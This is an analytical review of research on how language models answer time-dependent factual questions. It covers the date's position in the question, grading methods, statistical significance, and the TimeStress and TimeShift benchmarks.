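OpenEval and containment both matched the hand grades on all 50 sampled date answers, but Wallat and colleagues later found grading errors in other answers. GPT-4 correctly dated the founding of Reykjavík to "18 August 1786", and both methods marked it wrong because the reference said "18-08-1786". Wallat and colleagues then wrote a program that converts each answer to a calendar date before comparing it. They checked 100 answers from each model by hand and found 20 date formats, all of which the program could read.

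Date matching needs its own rules. The program reads "April 2020" as 1 April 2020, so it would match that answer only to the first of the month. It reads "11-10-2020" as 11 October because the prompt asked for the day first. It would be better to record how precise each date is and compare two answers at the coarser level. Most date-position questions ask for a name, but date matching matters when the answer is a date, as in the question about the planned year of the Tokyo Olympics.

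All these methods compare an answer with a reference, but measuring agreement means comparing two answers that may both be wrong. A method that works well with a reference may not work well here. For office holders and football teams, it is probably safest to convert every answer to a standard name, using a list that includes aliases, and then check whether the two names are identical. People can judge any answers that don't match the list.

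Poor answer matching can account for much of a model's apparent sensitivity to wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared rigid scoring rules with a language model as judge. The standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across prompts was 0.28 under the rigid rules and 0.005 under the judge. The paper concludes that earlier findings of sensitivity are largely a product of the scoring. That may be true of average accuracy, but the average can stay stable while many individual answers change, so the result doesn't show how often they do.

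A judge's labels also vary. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers should measure a judge's sensitivity to wording rather than assume it has none. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a judge at temperature 0 gave the same label on 93–97% of identical reruns. When the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, agreement was lower, at 0.68–0.72 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

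Matching errors matter most when the model is stable. Suppose a judge marks 5% of matching pairs as different and 5% of differing pairs as matching. The invented model's measured flip rate would be 48.2% instead of 48%, because the errors nearly cancel. A model with a true flip rate of 2% would have a measured rate of 6.8%. Scoring the repeated questions with the same judge helps because its errors also raise the baseline, unless one date order leads the model to phrase its answers differently.

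### Refusals

In the Corradi example, Wallat and colleagues counted "No answer" to the date-first question as inconsistent with "Fiorentina". That is reasonable, because only one of the wordings would help a user. But unlike a change between two names, this inconsistency doesn't prove that the model gave a wrong answer.

Refusals should therefore be a separate category, as in the grading by Faghih and colleagues. A refusal isn't a right answer, so it lowers accuracy and retention. Two refusals match, but they aren't evidence that the model holds a stable belief about the fact. In a SimpleQA sample, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 95% of the questions. In the main test, its grade differed from the majority grade on only 2.6% of questions, one of the lowest rates for any model, though it got about 1% of them right.

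It helps to report agreement twice, once for all pairs and once for the pairs where the model answered both versions. If 12 of the 22 identical wrong answers in the invented test were refusals of both versions, and there were no other refusals, agreement would fall from 52% of all pairs to 45% (40 of 88) of the pairs with two answers. The second figure should always come with the number of pairs left out, since a model could otherwise improve its score by refusing questions where it tends to change its answer.

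### Generated text or probabilities

A test can avoid matching free text altogether by measuring how probable a model finds a given answer. Ammar Khodja and colleagues did this for changes of date. They took a question with its answer, such as "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama", and compared the probability of the answer with its probability when the year was 1998. The model passed a comparison if

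Pr(*o* | *s*, *r*, τ⁺) > Pr(*o* | *s*, *r*, τ⁻)

where τ⁺ is a date inside the validity period and τ⁻ is one outside it. They combined many such comparisons into their scores for each fact.

To apply the same approach to the position of the date, one would keep the year fixed and compare the probability of the right answer in the two orders. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Because the answer is the same in both orders, its length doesn't bias the comparison. Comparing probabilities would show the drop from 95% to 55%, which is not visible in text generated at temperature 0, and would not require asking each question many times.

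But a higher probability doesn't necessarily change what the model writes. If the right answer rises from 2% to 4% while a wrong one stays at 60%, the user will usually see the same mistake. Ammar Khodja and colleagues compare one answer under two dates, so a model could pass the test on Obama in 2011 while still giving George W. Bush a higher probability for that year. Including several rival answers would help, but the researcher has to choose them in advance and may leave out the one the model rates most probable.

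The result also depends on the exact wording of the answer. A model may give "Manchester City" a low probability right after the question because it tends to begin its answer with "He played for". If the position of the date affects how often the model begins this way, the measured probability will change even though the model would name the same team. A refusal can go unnoticed for the same reason.

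Generated text is a better guide than probabilities to what users will see, and it is often the only evidence available because many companies don't reveal the full probabilities. Ok and colleagues used probabilities for 41 open models but scored the three closed ones from their replies. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability of an answer directly after the question may poorly predict its final answer.

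## What happened when the date moved from the end to the start

Wallat and colleagues published their study in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2025. Moving the date was one of the study's eight tests and covered 3,000 questions.

The questions came from ArchivalQA, a collection of 532,444 question-answer pairs that a program generated from *New York Times* articles published between 1987 and 2007. Many are about minor details of the news, which makes them hard. GPT-4 got about 40% of ArchivalQA questions right, compared with 82% on TemporalQuestions, a set of 1,000 human-written questions about major events.

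The six models date from 2023 and 2024. Five are open models that anyone can download: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Gemma 2 27B from Google, Qwen 2.5 32B from Alibaba, Jamba 1.5 Mini from AI21 Labs and Command R+ from Cohere. The number before "B" is the model's parameter count in billions. The sixth is the November 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Wallat and colleagues ran Jamba and Command R+ in compressed form, storing each parameter less precisely to save memory.

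The prompts for these closed-book tests contained no worked examples. Wallat and colleagues used standard prompts and didn't try to find the best one for each model. They also report only one run of each test, explaining that they wanted to describe the models rather than show that one is better than another.

### The scores

These are the accuracies according to OpenEval, the grading method that agreed best with their hand grades for ordinary questions.

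| Model | Date-last | Date-first | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3% | 27.6% | 1.3 | 4.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35.2% | 36.4% | 1.2 | 3.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 29.8% | 30.0% | 0.2 | 0.6% |
| Jamba 1.5 | 38.5% | 39.9% | 1.4 | 3.5% |
| Command R+ | 40.4% | 40.7% | 0.3 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4 | 43.1% | 44.4% | 1.3 | 2.9% |

The last column gives the gains as Wallat and colleagues report them, as percentages of the date-last score. Llama's relative gain of 4.8% means 1.3 more right answers per hundred questions, not about five. GPT-4 also gained 1.3 points, but its relative gain is smaller because it started from a higher score. The average gain across the six models was just under one point.

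Wallat and colleagues also tried telling three of the models that they were historians. On ArchivalQA, this raised Llama's accuracy by 0.4 points and Jamba's by 0.7, and lowered Command R+'s by 1.0. So moving the date changed accuracy about as much as telling the models they were historians.

Which models gained most also depends on the grader. When graded by string containment, the models gained about 0.7 points on average. By that measure, Command R+ gained 1.1 points instead of 0.3, Jamba gained 0.3 instead of 1.4, and Qwen fell from 24.8% to 24.5%.

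BEM's much larger gains include a 20-point rise for Jamba, from 47.0% to 67.2%. It's hard to believe that Jamba's answers improved that much when the other two graders' scores changed so little. BEM takes the question as one of its inputs. If Wallat and colleagues gave it the reworded question, moving the date changed the grader's input as well as the model's, and BEM may have given higher scores to the same answers when the date came first. OpenEval also uses the question, so a little of its one-point gain could have the same cause. Containment doesn't use the question, so its small positive average is useful supporting evidence, though a model's phrasing can still affect the score.

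### How many answers could have changed

These accuracies don't show how many answers changed. Llama had a net gain of 39 right answers, or 1.3% of the 3,000 questions. If it gained 39 and lost none, correctness changed on only those 1.3%. But it could also have lost all 789 answers it got right with the date at the end and gained 828 others, in which case correctness changed on 53.9% of the questions.

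Whether the gains are statistically significant is uncertain for the same reason. McNemar's test compares the net gain with the total number of pairs on which correctness changed. A net gain of 39 is significant at the 5% level only if that total is below about 396, or 13.2% of the questions. The table gives the limit for each of the six models.

| Model | Net gain in questions | Possible share with changed correctness | Significant only if fewer than |
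|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 1.3–53.9% | 396 pairs changed |
| Gemma 2 27B | 36 | 1.2–71.6% | 338 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 6 | 0.2–59.8% | 10 |
| Jamba 1.5 | 42 | 1.4–78.4% | 460 |
| Command R+ | 9 | 0.3–81.1% | 22 |
| GPT-4 | 39 | 1.3–87.5% | 396 |

The gains for Qwen and Command R+ are almost certainly within the range of chance. They would fall outside it only if rewording the 3,000 questions changed the correctness of fewer than 10 answers for Qwen and fewer than 22 for Command R+, which isn't plausible. The results for the other four models could be within the range of chance or outside it.

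Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's original and majority grades differed on 13.9% of SimpleQA questions. If moving the date changed Llama's correctness that often, about 417 pairs would have changed, and the gain of 39 would fall just short of significance. This estimate is rough because the 13.9% comes from a different model, a different benchmark and a broader kind of rewording. Moving a date changes the text very little, which is a reason to expect fewer changes, though there may be more because Llama 3.1 8B is much weaker than GPT-4.1.

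Wallat and colleagues could have settled this with the answers they already had, but their appendix of full results doesn't include the paired counts either. They say their code repository includes the prompts and settings, and they estimate that running all the tests takes about a day per model on one graphics processor. So someone could rerun the positioning test on the five open models with little compute and count the pairs.

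*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), a later paper on a related problem, shows why it is useful to count changed answers as well as measure accuracy. It changed the date in the system prompt and used an exact McNemar test on the paired results. Only Llama 3 models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, even with dates the researchers had found by searching for ones that caused problems. But some answers changed between plausible dates for every combination of model and benchmark, so accuracy alone would have made most of the models look unaffected.

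The GPT-4 results also hint at how much scores vary between runs. GPT-4's date-last accuracy is 43.1% in the positioning test but 43.3% in the results for removing the date and for replacing it with a relative phrase. The other five models have identical date-last scores in both places, so the questions were probably the same. Wallat and colleagues don't explain the difference. If it comes from a second run of GPT-4, repeating the test changed GPT-4's score as much as moving the date changed Qwen's.

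### Six gains on the same questions

The best argument for a real effect is that all six models improved. If the date's position made no difference and each model were equally likely to improve or get worse, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold for significance.

The calculation assumes that the six results are independent, but they aren't, because every model answered the same 3,000 questions. If the date-first wording happened to make 40 of those questions clearer, several models could gain from the same 40, and their agreement would reflect this sample more than date-first questions in general. A better analysis would average each question's change over the six models and then test the 3,000 averages, but that also requires the results for individual questions. The result also depends on the grader. Under containment, five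 models improve and one gets worse, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time, even if the models were independent.

A few faulty pairs among these unchecked questions could also affect the result, since a net gain of 39 is only a little over 1% of the set. But if moving the date changed a question's meaning, the date-first answer would more often look wrong, because the reference answer belongs to the original, date-last question. Faulty pairs may therefore have hidden part of a real effect.

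Only a bigger test could reliably detect an effect of this size. If the true gain is one point and correctness changes on 13% of pairs, a test would need about 10,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain in one model, according to Kotawala's formula. ArchivalQA is large enough that finding that many shouldn't be hard.

The positioning test used questions from ArchivalQA, and adding more of them wouldn't show how far the result extends. ArchivalQA covers news in general, and many of its questions concern a single event, so the year may be redundant. Position might matter more in Time-Sensitive-QA, a set built from facts that change over time, such as who held a post, because a model has to use the year to choose between several holders. Wallat and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on that set but didn't include it in the positioning test.

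### Rewriting 1,000 new questions

Wallat and colleagues then rewrote 1,000 new questions into forms that the models had handled better. Their abstract's claim that the findings improve performance on questions about time "by up to 55%" comes from this test. Most of that gain came from adding a date to questions that had none, while moving an existing date from the end to the front helped much less.

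| Model | Date-last | Date-first | Gain in points | Net gain in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 39.2% | 40.9% | 1.7 | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 42.2% | 43.5% | 1.3 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35.7% | 35.5% | −0.2 | −2 |

The largest of these gains, for Command R+, is 4.3% in relative terms, which would account for little of a 55% gain. If adding a date raised a score by 49%, and moving the date to the front then raised the new score by 4.3%, the total gain would be 55%, nearly all of it from adding the date.

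Adding a date should help this much, since a question about a dated fact often has no single answer without one. The 55% is a good reason to include dates in questions, but it is weak evidence about where to put them. A program that rewrites users' questions would also have to know which date each user meant.

The positioning test gave mixed results when repeated on the new questions. Command R+, which had barely gained in the main test, now gained the most, while Gemma 2 went from a gain of 1.2 points to a small loss. Such reversals are to be expected with only 1,000 questions. If correctness changed on 13% of pairs, the margin of error for each gain would be about 2.2 points either way, which is larger than any of the three gains. On these questions alone, Command R+'s gain would be statistically significant only if correctness changed on fewer than 76 pairs, and GPT-4's only if it changed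 on fewer than 44.

The evidence is strongest for GPT-4, which gained 1.3 points in both tests. Across the two tests combined, it gave 52 more correct answers on 4,000 questions with the date first, which would be significant if correctness changed on fewer than about 700 pairs, or 17.6%. This assumes that both tests used the same grader, as the similar date-last scores suggest. For the combined gains of the other models to be significant, correctness would have to change on fewer than about 7.5% of pairs for Gemma 2 and 4.4% for Command R+. So there is a fair case that a late-2023 version of GPT-4 did slightly better with the date first, and a weaker case for the others.

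Wallat and colleagues recommend starting a question with its date for the best accuracy, which takes no extra effort and may help a little. They also hold that a robust model should do equally well whether the date comes at the start or the end, and these six models came close to that in average accuracy.

### Newer models

No published study appears to compare putting the date at the start with putting it at the end for models released in 2025 or 2026, including reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Several studies are similar, but each changes something else or keeps the date in one place.

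Ammar Khodja and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to begin every question with "In [YEAR],". *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024) compared different wordings of a date placed before the description of an event. The most accurate wording, "It is" followed by the day, month and year, reached 12.3% accuracy on three small models, and prefixes that began with the year did worse. Because the date always came before the description, this comparison tested the order of the parts within a date and not the date's position in the question.

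Niwa and colleagues, whose study appeared in November 2026, explain that they didn't vary the order because their prompts are unfinished sentences, so the answer has to come last. Putting the year after the name would mean either changing the grammar or writing something unusual, like "Cristiano Ronaldo in 2010 played for", and a model might then react to the odd wording instead of the position of the year. They conclude that testing word order requires a language in which both orders are natural. Their reasoning is sound for unfinished sentences, but complete questions mostly avoid the problem because the answer follows the question mark in either order.

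*Evaluating Temporal Consistency in Multi-Turn Language Models* (2026) tested rewording more generally. The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the questions in 10,000 multi-turn conversations while keeping the people, dates and correct answers the same. Overall performance stayed broadly similar, although some models failed to keep to the intended period more often. Some rewrites may have moved a date within the question, but the comparison doesn't separate these from other rewordings.

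The closest recent work is *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), which tested 67 models on Vietnam's redrawn provinces. For some of them, it compared giving today's date in the system prompt, in the question, in an earlier turn of the conversation or through a tool. For most of those models, a date in the question prevented more outdated answers than the same date in the system prompt. Where the date appears in the whole input can therefore matter a lot for recent models, but this comparison doesn't show whether the start or the end of the question is better.

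Reasoning models might be less sensitive to the order, because they can restate the question and its date in their own words before answering. Wallat and colleagues didn't test this. They asked three of their models to reason step by step, but without moving the date, and the grading methods gave very different results. Llama's accuracy on ArchivalQA rose from 23.2% to 36.1% under OpenEval and fell from 18.5% to 3.3% under containment. A test of reasoning models would therefore need a more reliable way to extract and compare final answers before it could detect a one-point effect of moving the date.

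## Whether the answer follows the date

A model that gives the same name for every year would get a perfect agreement score, so a test also has to change the year and check whether the answer changes when it should.

### A joint criterion

Both checks fit into one criterion. Write *A*(*y*, last) for the model's answer about year *y* when the date comes last, and *A*(*y*, first) for its answer when the date comes first. Take two years, *y* and *z*, that have different true answers. The model passes if

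*A*(*y*, last) = *A*(*y*, first)

*A*(*z*, last) = *A*(*z*, first)

*A*(*y*, last) ≠ *A*(*z*, last)

If the true answer is the same in both years, the third line becomes an equality and all four answers should match.

Gerhard Schröder was chancellor of Germany throughout 2001 and 2004, and Angela Merkel was chancellor throughout 2010. Of the three pairs these years form, the answer should stay the same for 2001 and 2004 and change for the two pairs that include 2010. The table shows five invented models. Each cell gives the date-last answer, then the date-first answer.

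| Invented model | 2001 | 2004 | 2010 | Agreement | Year pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Schröder, Schröder | Schröder, Schröder | Merkel, Merkel | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Stuck on one name | Merkel, Merkel | Merkel, Merkel | Merkel, Merkel | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Changes too often | Schröder, Schröder | Kohl, Kohl | Merkel, Merkel | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Upset by word order | Schröder, Kohl | Schröder, Schröder | Merkel, Merkel | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
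| One chancellor behind | Kohl, Kohl | Kohl, Kohl | Schröder, Schröder | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Four of the five models have perfect agreement. The stuck model passes only the pair whose true answer stays the same and fails both pairs whose true answers differ, so it's best to report the two kinds of pair separately. The model that is one chancellor behind passes every pair despite giving six wrong answers, so accuracy has to be measured as well.

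The criterion also makes guesses less likely to be mistaken for date sensitivity. A model that picked at random among these three chancellors would change its answer between two years two-thirds of the time. To pass the joint criterion on a pair with different true answers, it would have to pick the same name in both word orders for each year, and different names for the two years. With *k* equally likely names, the chance of passing is (*k* − 1)/*k*³, which is 2 in 27, or about 7%, for three names.

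The main published tests each cover only part of this. Wallat and colleagues moved the date and changed the year in separate tests, and their totals don't show how many questions would pass both.

### Removing the date

Deleting the date from a question is the simplest way to check whether the date matters. When Wallat and colleagues did this, their six models lost between 39.5% and 48.9% of the answers they had got right with the date included. A model that ignored dates would have lost few, so these models don't ignore them.

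But many of the lost answers may not be mistakes. Without its year, "Who was chancellor of Germany in 2001?" becomes "Who was chancellor of Germany?", and a model from 2023 could reasonably answer Olaf Scholz, who held the office then. A grader that still counts only Schröder as correct would mark this wrong. The model used the date when the question gave one and otherwise assumed the present, which is what most users would want.

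We can't tell from the answers that stayed correct whether the year was redundant or the model defaults to a name that happened to be right. Asking the question again with a different year would distinguish these cases.

Some answers would also have changed if the same question had been asked again, and others would have changed because the question became shorter. Questions with a redundant year, such as the one about the first person on the Moon, provide a rough control for both effects.

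Having a date probably matters far more than where it goes, but these losses can't be compared directly with the one-point gain from moving the date. The removal figure includes every right answer that was lost, while the one-point gain is gains minus losses.

### Shifting the year

Wallat and colleagues also shifted the years in their questions, by one year and ten years among other amounts. A lower score after such a shift can mean that the model correctly followed the date. If 2001 becomes 2011, the right answer changes from Schröder to Merkel. A grader that keeps the original reference answer would mark a model wrong for switching to Merkel and right for staying with Schröder.

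What a model should do depends on the question:

- For an office with long terms, a shift of one year usually leaves the right answer alone, so a changed answer is usually an error. A shift of ten years usually changes it.
- For something that happens every year, such as a prize or a championship, even a one-year shift normally changes the right answer.
- For a single event, the shifted question rests on a false premise. "Who was the first person to walk on the Moon in 1979?" could get the reply "Neil Armstrong, but in 1969", which is more helpful than a refusal.

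A single score for all three kinds of question mixes correct changes with errors. Grading each shifted question against the right answer for its new year avoids this. That is easy for offices and sports teams if the test has a full list of holders with their dates, but much harder for questions drawn from old news articles.

The published numbers also have a problem. In the preprint, several models have identical scores for shifts of one year and ten years, and the appendix shows the same pattern, exactly or nearly, on almost every metric. This is odd because the longer shift should change the right answer more often. If a fact holds for eight years and the question's year is equally likely to fall anywhere in that period, moving the year forward by one takes it out of the period about one time in eight, while moving it forward by ten always does.

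Even if the two shifts were equally hard, exact ties should be uncommon. Suppose a test has 3,000 questions and correctness differs between the two shifts on 13% of them. A model's two scores would match to a tenth of a point only about 6% of the time, and several matches at once would be much rarer. Wallat and colleagues mention repeating events, but these don't explain the ties. One possible explanation is an error in copying the results.

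Until somebody explains the ties, the shift scores in the study by Wallat and colleagues are poor evidence about how models react to a changed year. The study's published record lists a revised second version, so anyone who wants to use the scores should check them there first.

### TimeStress

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested changed dates more carefully with TimeStress, a dataset they built. It replaced a smaller set of 600 facts that they used in the first version of their paper, *On the Robustness of Temporal Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025).

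TimeStress has 521,000 statements about 2,003 facts, covering 86 relations such as spouse, employer and head of state. The facts all involve people, places or organisations with heavily visited Wikipedia pages. Each statement consists of a date, a question and an answer, as in "In July 1907, who was Mileva Marić married to? Albert Einstein". TimeStress measures sensitivity to the date, but because the date always comes first, it cannot show whether models give the same answer when the date appears elsewhere in the question.

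For each fact, Ammar Khodja and colleagues sampled dates from a span centred on the middle of the validity period. The span extends five times the length of that period in each direction, but stops at 2020. On average, a fact has 11 correct dates and 74 incorrect ones. Each date comes in three precisions, such as 2004, March 2004 and 24 March 2004, with the month and day chosen at random.

They then compared every correct date with every incorrect date. The model wins a comparison if it finds the answer more probable after the correct date. If *C* is the set of correct dates and *I* the set of incorrect ones, the *win rate* for a fact is

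*W* = comparisons won / (|*C*| × |*I*|)

With 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates, there are 814 comparisons, and a model guessing at random would win about half of them. A model is *robust* on a fact if it wins every comparison for that fact (*W* = 1). Its robustness score is the share of facts on which it is robust.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested 18 models. The five most robust had win rates of 78–87%. The best, gemma-2-27b-it, a 2024 Google model further trained to follow instructions, was perfect on 17% of facts when the dates were years, and on 11% when the test included all three precisions.

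These results are compatible because robustness is a strict standard. A model is robust on a fact only if it gives every correct date a higher probability than every incorrect date. Suppose one incorrect year scores above all 11 correct ones, and all the other incorrect years score below them. The model loses 11 of 814 comparisons, so its win rate is still 98.6%, but it is not robust on that fact.

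So the 11% doesn't mean the model has learned nothing about when the other 89% of facts were true. Robustness also tends to fall as a test adds dates, because each one is another chance to fail, and Ammar Khodja and colleagues point out that more dates could lower their scores further. The score is more useful for comparing models on the same test than for estimating how many facts a model has learned.

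The score depends heavily on the test. In the first version of the study, the same Gemma model was perfect on about 27% of facts over all three precisions. That version used the 100 most popular facts for each of six relations, with hand-written question templates and an average of 9 correct and 56 incorrect dates per fact. The final version has less popular facts, more varied questions and more dates per fact. All of these changes could have lowered the score, but the versions differ in too many ways to say how much each change contributed.

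Some labels in the first version were also doubtful. It treated 30 December 2018 as a correct date for Andrés Iniesta playing for Barcelona, because its data gave the end of his time there only as "2018". He had left for the Japanese club Vissel Kobe that summer, so a model could lose comparisons because it correctly treated the December date as wrong. The final version discards months and days that fall within a transitional year, which should remove such cases as long as a player's last year at a club counts as transitional.

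The input format also made some difference. When the researchers presented the question as a user's message and the answer as the model's reply, robustness fell on average, most noticeably for the Gemma 2 models. But the effect varied between models, and scores remained low in both formats.

### Errors on distant dates

A model that puts a fact one year too late has made an understandable mistake. It would be stranger if it found Barack Obama a more likely president in 1980 than in 2011. To separate these cases, Ammar Khodja and colleagues measured how far each date lies from the validity period, relative to the period's length:

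α = (*t* − *m*) / *d*

Here *t* is the middle of the date in the question, *m* is the middle of the validity period and *d* is that period's length. Dates within the period have α between −½ and ½. Obama's presidency lasted eight years and its midpoint was in January 2013, so the year 2004 has an α of about −1.1 and 1980 has an α of about −4.1.

They then looked at facts on which a model had a win rate of at least 95%, which suggests that it had learned roughly when each fact was true. In the remaining errors, the model ranked an incorrect year above a correct one. The table shows how many of those incorrect years were distant.

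| Distance from the midpoint | Years this would cover for Obama | Plain text | User's message and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 length | 2004 or earlier | 19% | 25% |
| At least 2 lengths | 1996 or earlier | 9% | 13% |
| At least 3 lengths | 1988 or earlier | 6% | 8% |
| At least 4 lengths | 1980 or earlier | 4% | 5% |

Most errors are close to the boundary of the validity period. In plain text, 81% involve years less than one period length from the period's midpoint, although at most about a fifth of the incorrect dates in the sampled span are that close. The models' probabilities also peak at transitional dates, so errors just outside a validity period are unsurprising.

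Still, even among facts with a win rate above 99%, some errors remain at four lengths or more. Ammar Khodja and colleagues call these distant errors rare but critical, since a person who knew when a fact was true wouldn't make them. That is a fair description, though some of the distant questions are very odd. One statement in TimeStress is about which party Abraham Lincoln belonged to in 1808, the year before his birth. Another gives Bruce Lee as Linda Lee Cadwell's spouse in 1929, before either of them was born.

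When a question asks who held an office, a distant date usually has a different right answer, and a model that has learned that answer can move probability from one name to the other. No name is right for Cadwell's husband in 1929, so a model can avoid the error only by detecting that the question makes no sense, which is a different skill from choosing among several office holders.

This might help explain a result that puzzled Ammar Khodja and colleagues. Win rates and robustness were higher for facts whose subject and relation had more alternative answers, though one might expect more alternatives to cause more confusion. Perhaps each alternative takes probability away from the answer in the years when that answer was wrong. Comparing incorrect dates that have another right answer with those that have none would test this.

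### From years to months and days

If Obama wasn't president at any time in 2004, he wasn't president in March 2004 or on 24 March 2004. A model that links a fact firmly to its dates should therefore do equally well whether the question gives a year, a month or a day. Ammar Khodja and colleagues took the facts on which a model was perfect at one of these precisions and checked whether it was also perfect at another. On average, the five most robust models failed this check 28% of the time.

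Of the facts that gemma-2-27b-it got perfect by year, 74% were also perfect by month, and its success rates for the other changes of precision ranged from 68% to 88%. The models generally had more trouble going from a coarse date to a finer one. Overall, the Gemma model got 17% of facts perfect by year and 11% perfect at all three precisions, so roughly two-thirds of the facts it got perfect by year stayed perfect when the test added months and days.

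The pass mark probably explains part of this. A fact that only just passes by year can fail by month if one probability changes slightly. Ammar Khodja and colleagues found that most of the inconsistency comes from dates near the edges of the validity period, and they suggest that a model unsure of those edges may have got its perfect score by chance. Away from the edges, results at different precisions matched almost perfectly, but never completely.

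On average, pairs of the five most robust models shared only 31% of their perfect facts. All five got only 34 of 384 facts perfect, where the 384 are apparently the facts that at least one of the five got perfect. These facts are well known, so the models could be expected to have learned many of the same ones. The small overlap is another reason to suspect that luck at the boundary plays some part in which facts pass.

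The researchers also tried explaining dates to the models. One prompt stated that years consist of months and months of days, and another added that a fact true for a whole year is true on every date within it. The explanations raised the average success rate from 73% to 76% in plain text and made no substantial difference in the message format. This small gain suggests that not knowing these rules wasn't the main cause of the failures. Knowing how months fit into years doesn't help much if a model is unsure when a fact started or stopped being true.

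TimeStress would be a good starting point for testing the joint criterion, because only the statements need to change. Moving each date to the end of its question would give a second win rate for every fact. A researcher could then see whether the model separates the same correct and incorrect dates in both orders. Ammar Khodja and colleagues acknowledge that models might do better with a different format, and moving the date is an obvious change to try.

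### Finding the date of a headline

*Time Awareness in Large Language Models* reverses the task by starting with a news headline and finding the date to which a model assigns the highest probability. The dataset contains over 8,000 events from 2018 to 2024, each with its exact day and four paraphrases.

The method, TimeShift, puts a date such as "It is April 13, 2022." in front of the headline and calculates the probability of the whole text. It does this for every year and picks the year whose text is most probable. If the year is right, it does the same for the months of that year, and then for the days of the month.

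The best model was the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. It chose the right year for 55.2% of events, compared with about 14% for random guessing among seven years. Given the right year, it chose the right month 42.1% of the time, and given the right month, it chose the right day 9.0% of the time. Multiplying the three gives 2.1% for the exact date.

So the probability of a headline does depend on the date in front of it. But TimeShift is a less direct measure of this than TimeStress, because it includes the probability of the date itself:

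log *P*(date and headline) = log *P*(date) + log *P*(headline | date)

The first term doesn't depend on the event. If a model assigns a higher probability to "It is 2020" than to "It is 2018", the score for every headline is biased towards 2020. TimeStress scores only the probability of the answer given the date, so common years get no such advantage.

Some of the errors were also unavoidable. Training data for nearly all of the models ended around December 2023 or early 2024, and the events are spread evenly over seven years, so about a seventh of them happened around or after the cutoff. As expected, accuracy fell for recent events.

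The wording of the date also mattered. In a comparison of date formats on a tenth of the dataset, the three small models chose the right year 31.5% of the time with formats that began "It is" and 26.9% with formats that began "On". The 12.3% for the best format is the average of its year, month and day accuracies, not the chance of getting an exact date right. The best year-first formats matched that format on years and did worse only on months and days, so they are not evidence that putting the year first makes a model worse at choosing the year.

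The paraphrases could show whether a model gives an event the same date when the event is described differently. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* defines stability as the chance that a model gets a paraphrase right, given that it got the original right. When models had to choose the year, the highest stability was 39.4%, again for the base version of Gemma 2 27B.

The 39.4% figure is hard to accept as defined. The model was right on 55.2% of the original headlines. If it was right on only 39.4% of the paraphrases of the headlines it got right, it must have done much worse on paraphrases overall, or done better on paraphrases of events it had originally got wrong. Two other readings are more plausible. The 39.4% may be the share of all events for which the model got both versions right, in which case it kept 71% of its right answers. Or stability may require all four paraphrases to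 be right, which is a much harder test. Until it's clear which reading applies, the figure doesn't show how often a paraphrase changes the year.

The paper also reports two stability scores as accuracies. It compares 38.17% with 33.05% for two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to show that training to follow instructions reduces accuracy, but their accuracies in choosing the year were 48.47% and 46.92%, a much smaller gap.

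### Testing current models

TimeStress and TimeShift both require the probability a model assigns to a particular text. *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that this rules out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude unless they provide these probabilities. The best models in both tests date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current systems.

Newer studies mostly have models write out their answers. Guan and colleagues included GPT-5 in their medical test and still found answers that fluctuated from year to year. But clinical guidelines are a hard subject, and a model that struggles with them may answer questions about heads of government very well.

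The joint criterion needs only written answers, so a researcher could apply it to any current model. The results from TimeStress suggest choosing one year soon after a change of office-holder, when errors are most likely; one later in the same term; and one many years away, when somebody else held the post. With 500 offices, three years, two word orders and two runs of each question, the test would need 6,000 short answers.

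## Other ways of naming or asking for the same time

Wallat and colleagues tested six models from 2023 and 2024 and found that moving the date to the front of a question changed average accuracy by only about one point. The same models lost far more correct answers when the question named the time differently or asked the model to supply it. But most of those changes also require the model to calculate something or recall another fact, so a wrong answer may come from the extra step rather than the new wording.

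The table starts from "Who was chancellor of Germany in 2006?", to which the answer is Angela Merkel.

| Change | New question | Extra step |
|---|---|---|
| Date moved to the front | In 2006, who was chancellor of Germany? | None |
| Another date format | Who was chancellor on 2006-07-03 (instead of 3 July 2006)? | None |
| Another calendar | Who was chancellor in the Islamic year 1427? | Convert the year |
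| Relative date | Who was chancellor 20 years ago? | Know the current year and subtract |
| Neighbouring event | Who became chancellor right after Gerhard Schröder? | Recall the order of the chancellors |
| Reversal | When was Angela Merkel chancellor? | Recall when she started and finished |
| Ordering | Did Merkel become chancellor before Barack Obama became president? | Recall two dates and compare them |

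### Relative dates

Wallat and colleagues replaced the year in 3,000 ArchivalQA questions with a phrase such as "17 years ago". Gemma 2 lost 27.9% of the answers it had got right with the year, which was the smallest loss. GPT-4 lost 29.7%, and Llama 3.1 had the largest loss, 50.0%.

These losses, like those from removing the date, aren't comparable with the one-point gain from moving it. The later test on 1,000 new questions is fairer because three models answered the same questions in all four forms.

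| Model | No date | Relative date | Year at the end | Year at the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 30.0% | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 20.6% | 27.4% | 35.7% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4 | 27.8% | 32.3% | 42.2% | 43.5% |

On average, replacing the relative date with a year added 8.5 points, and moving the year to the front added 0.9. Command R+ did barely better with a relative date than with no date.

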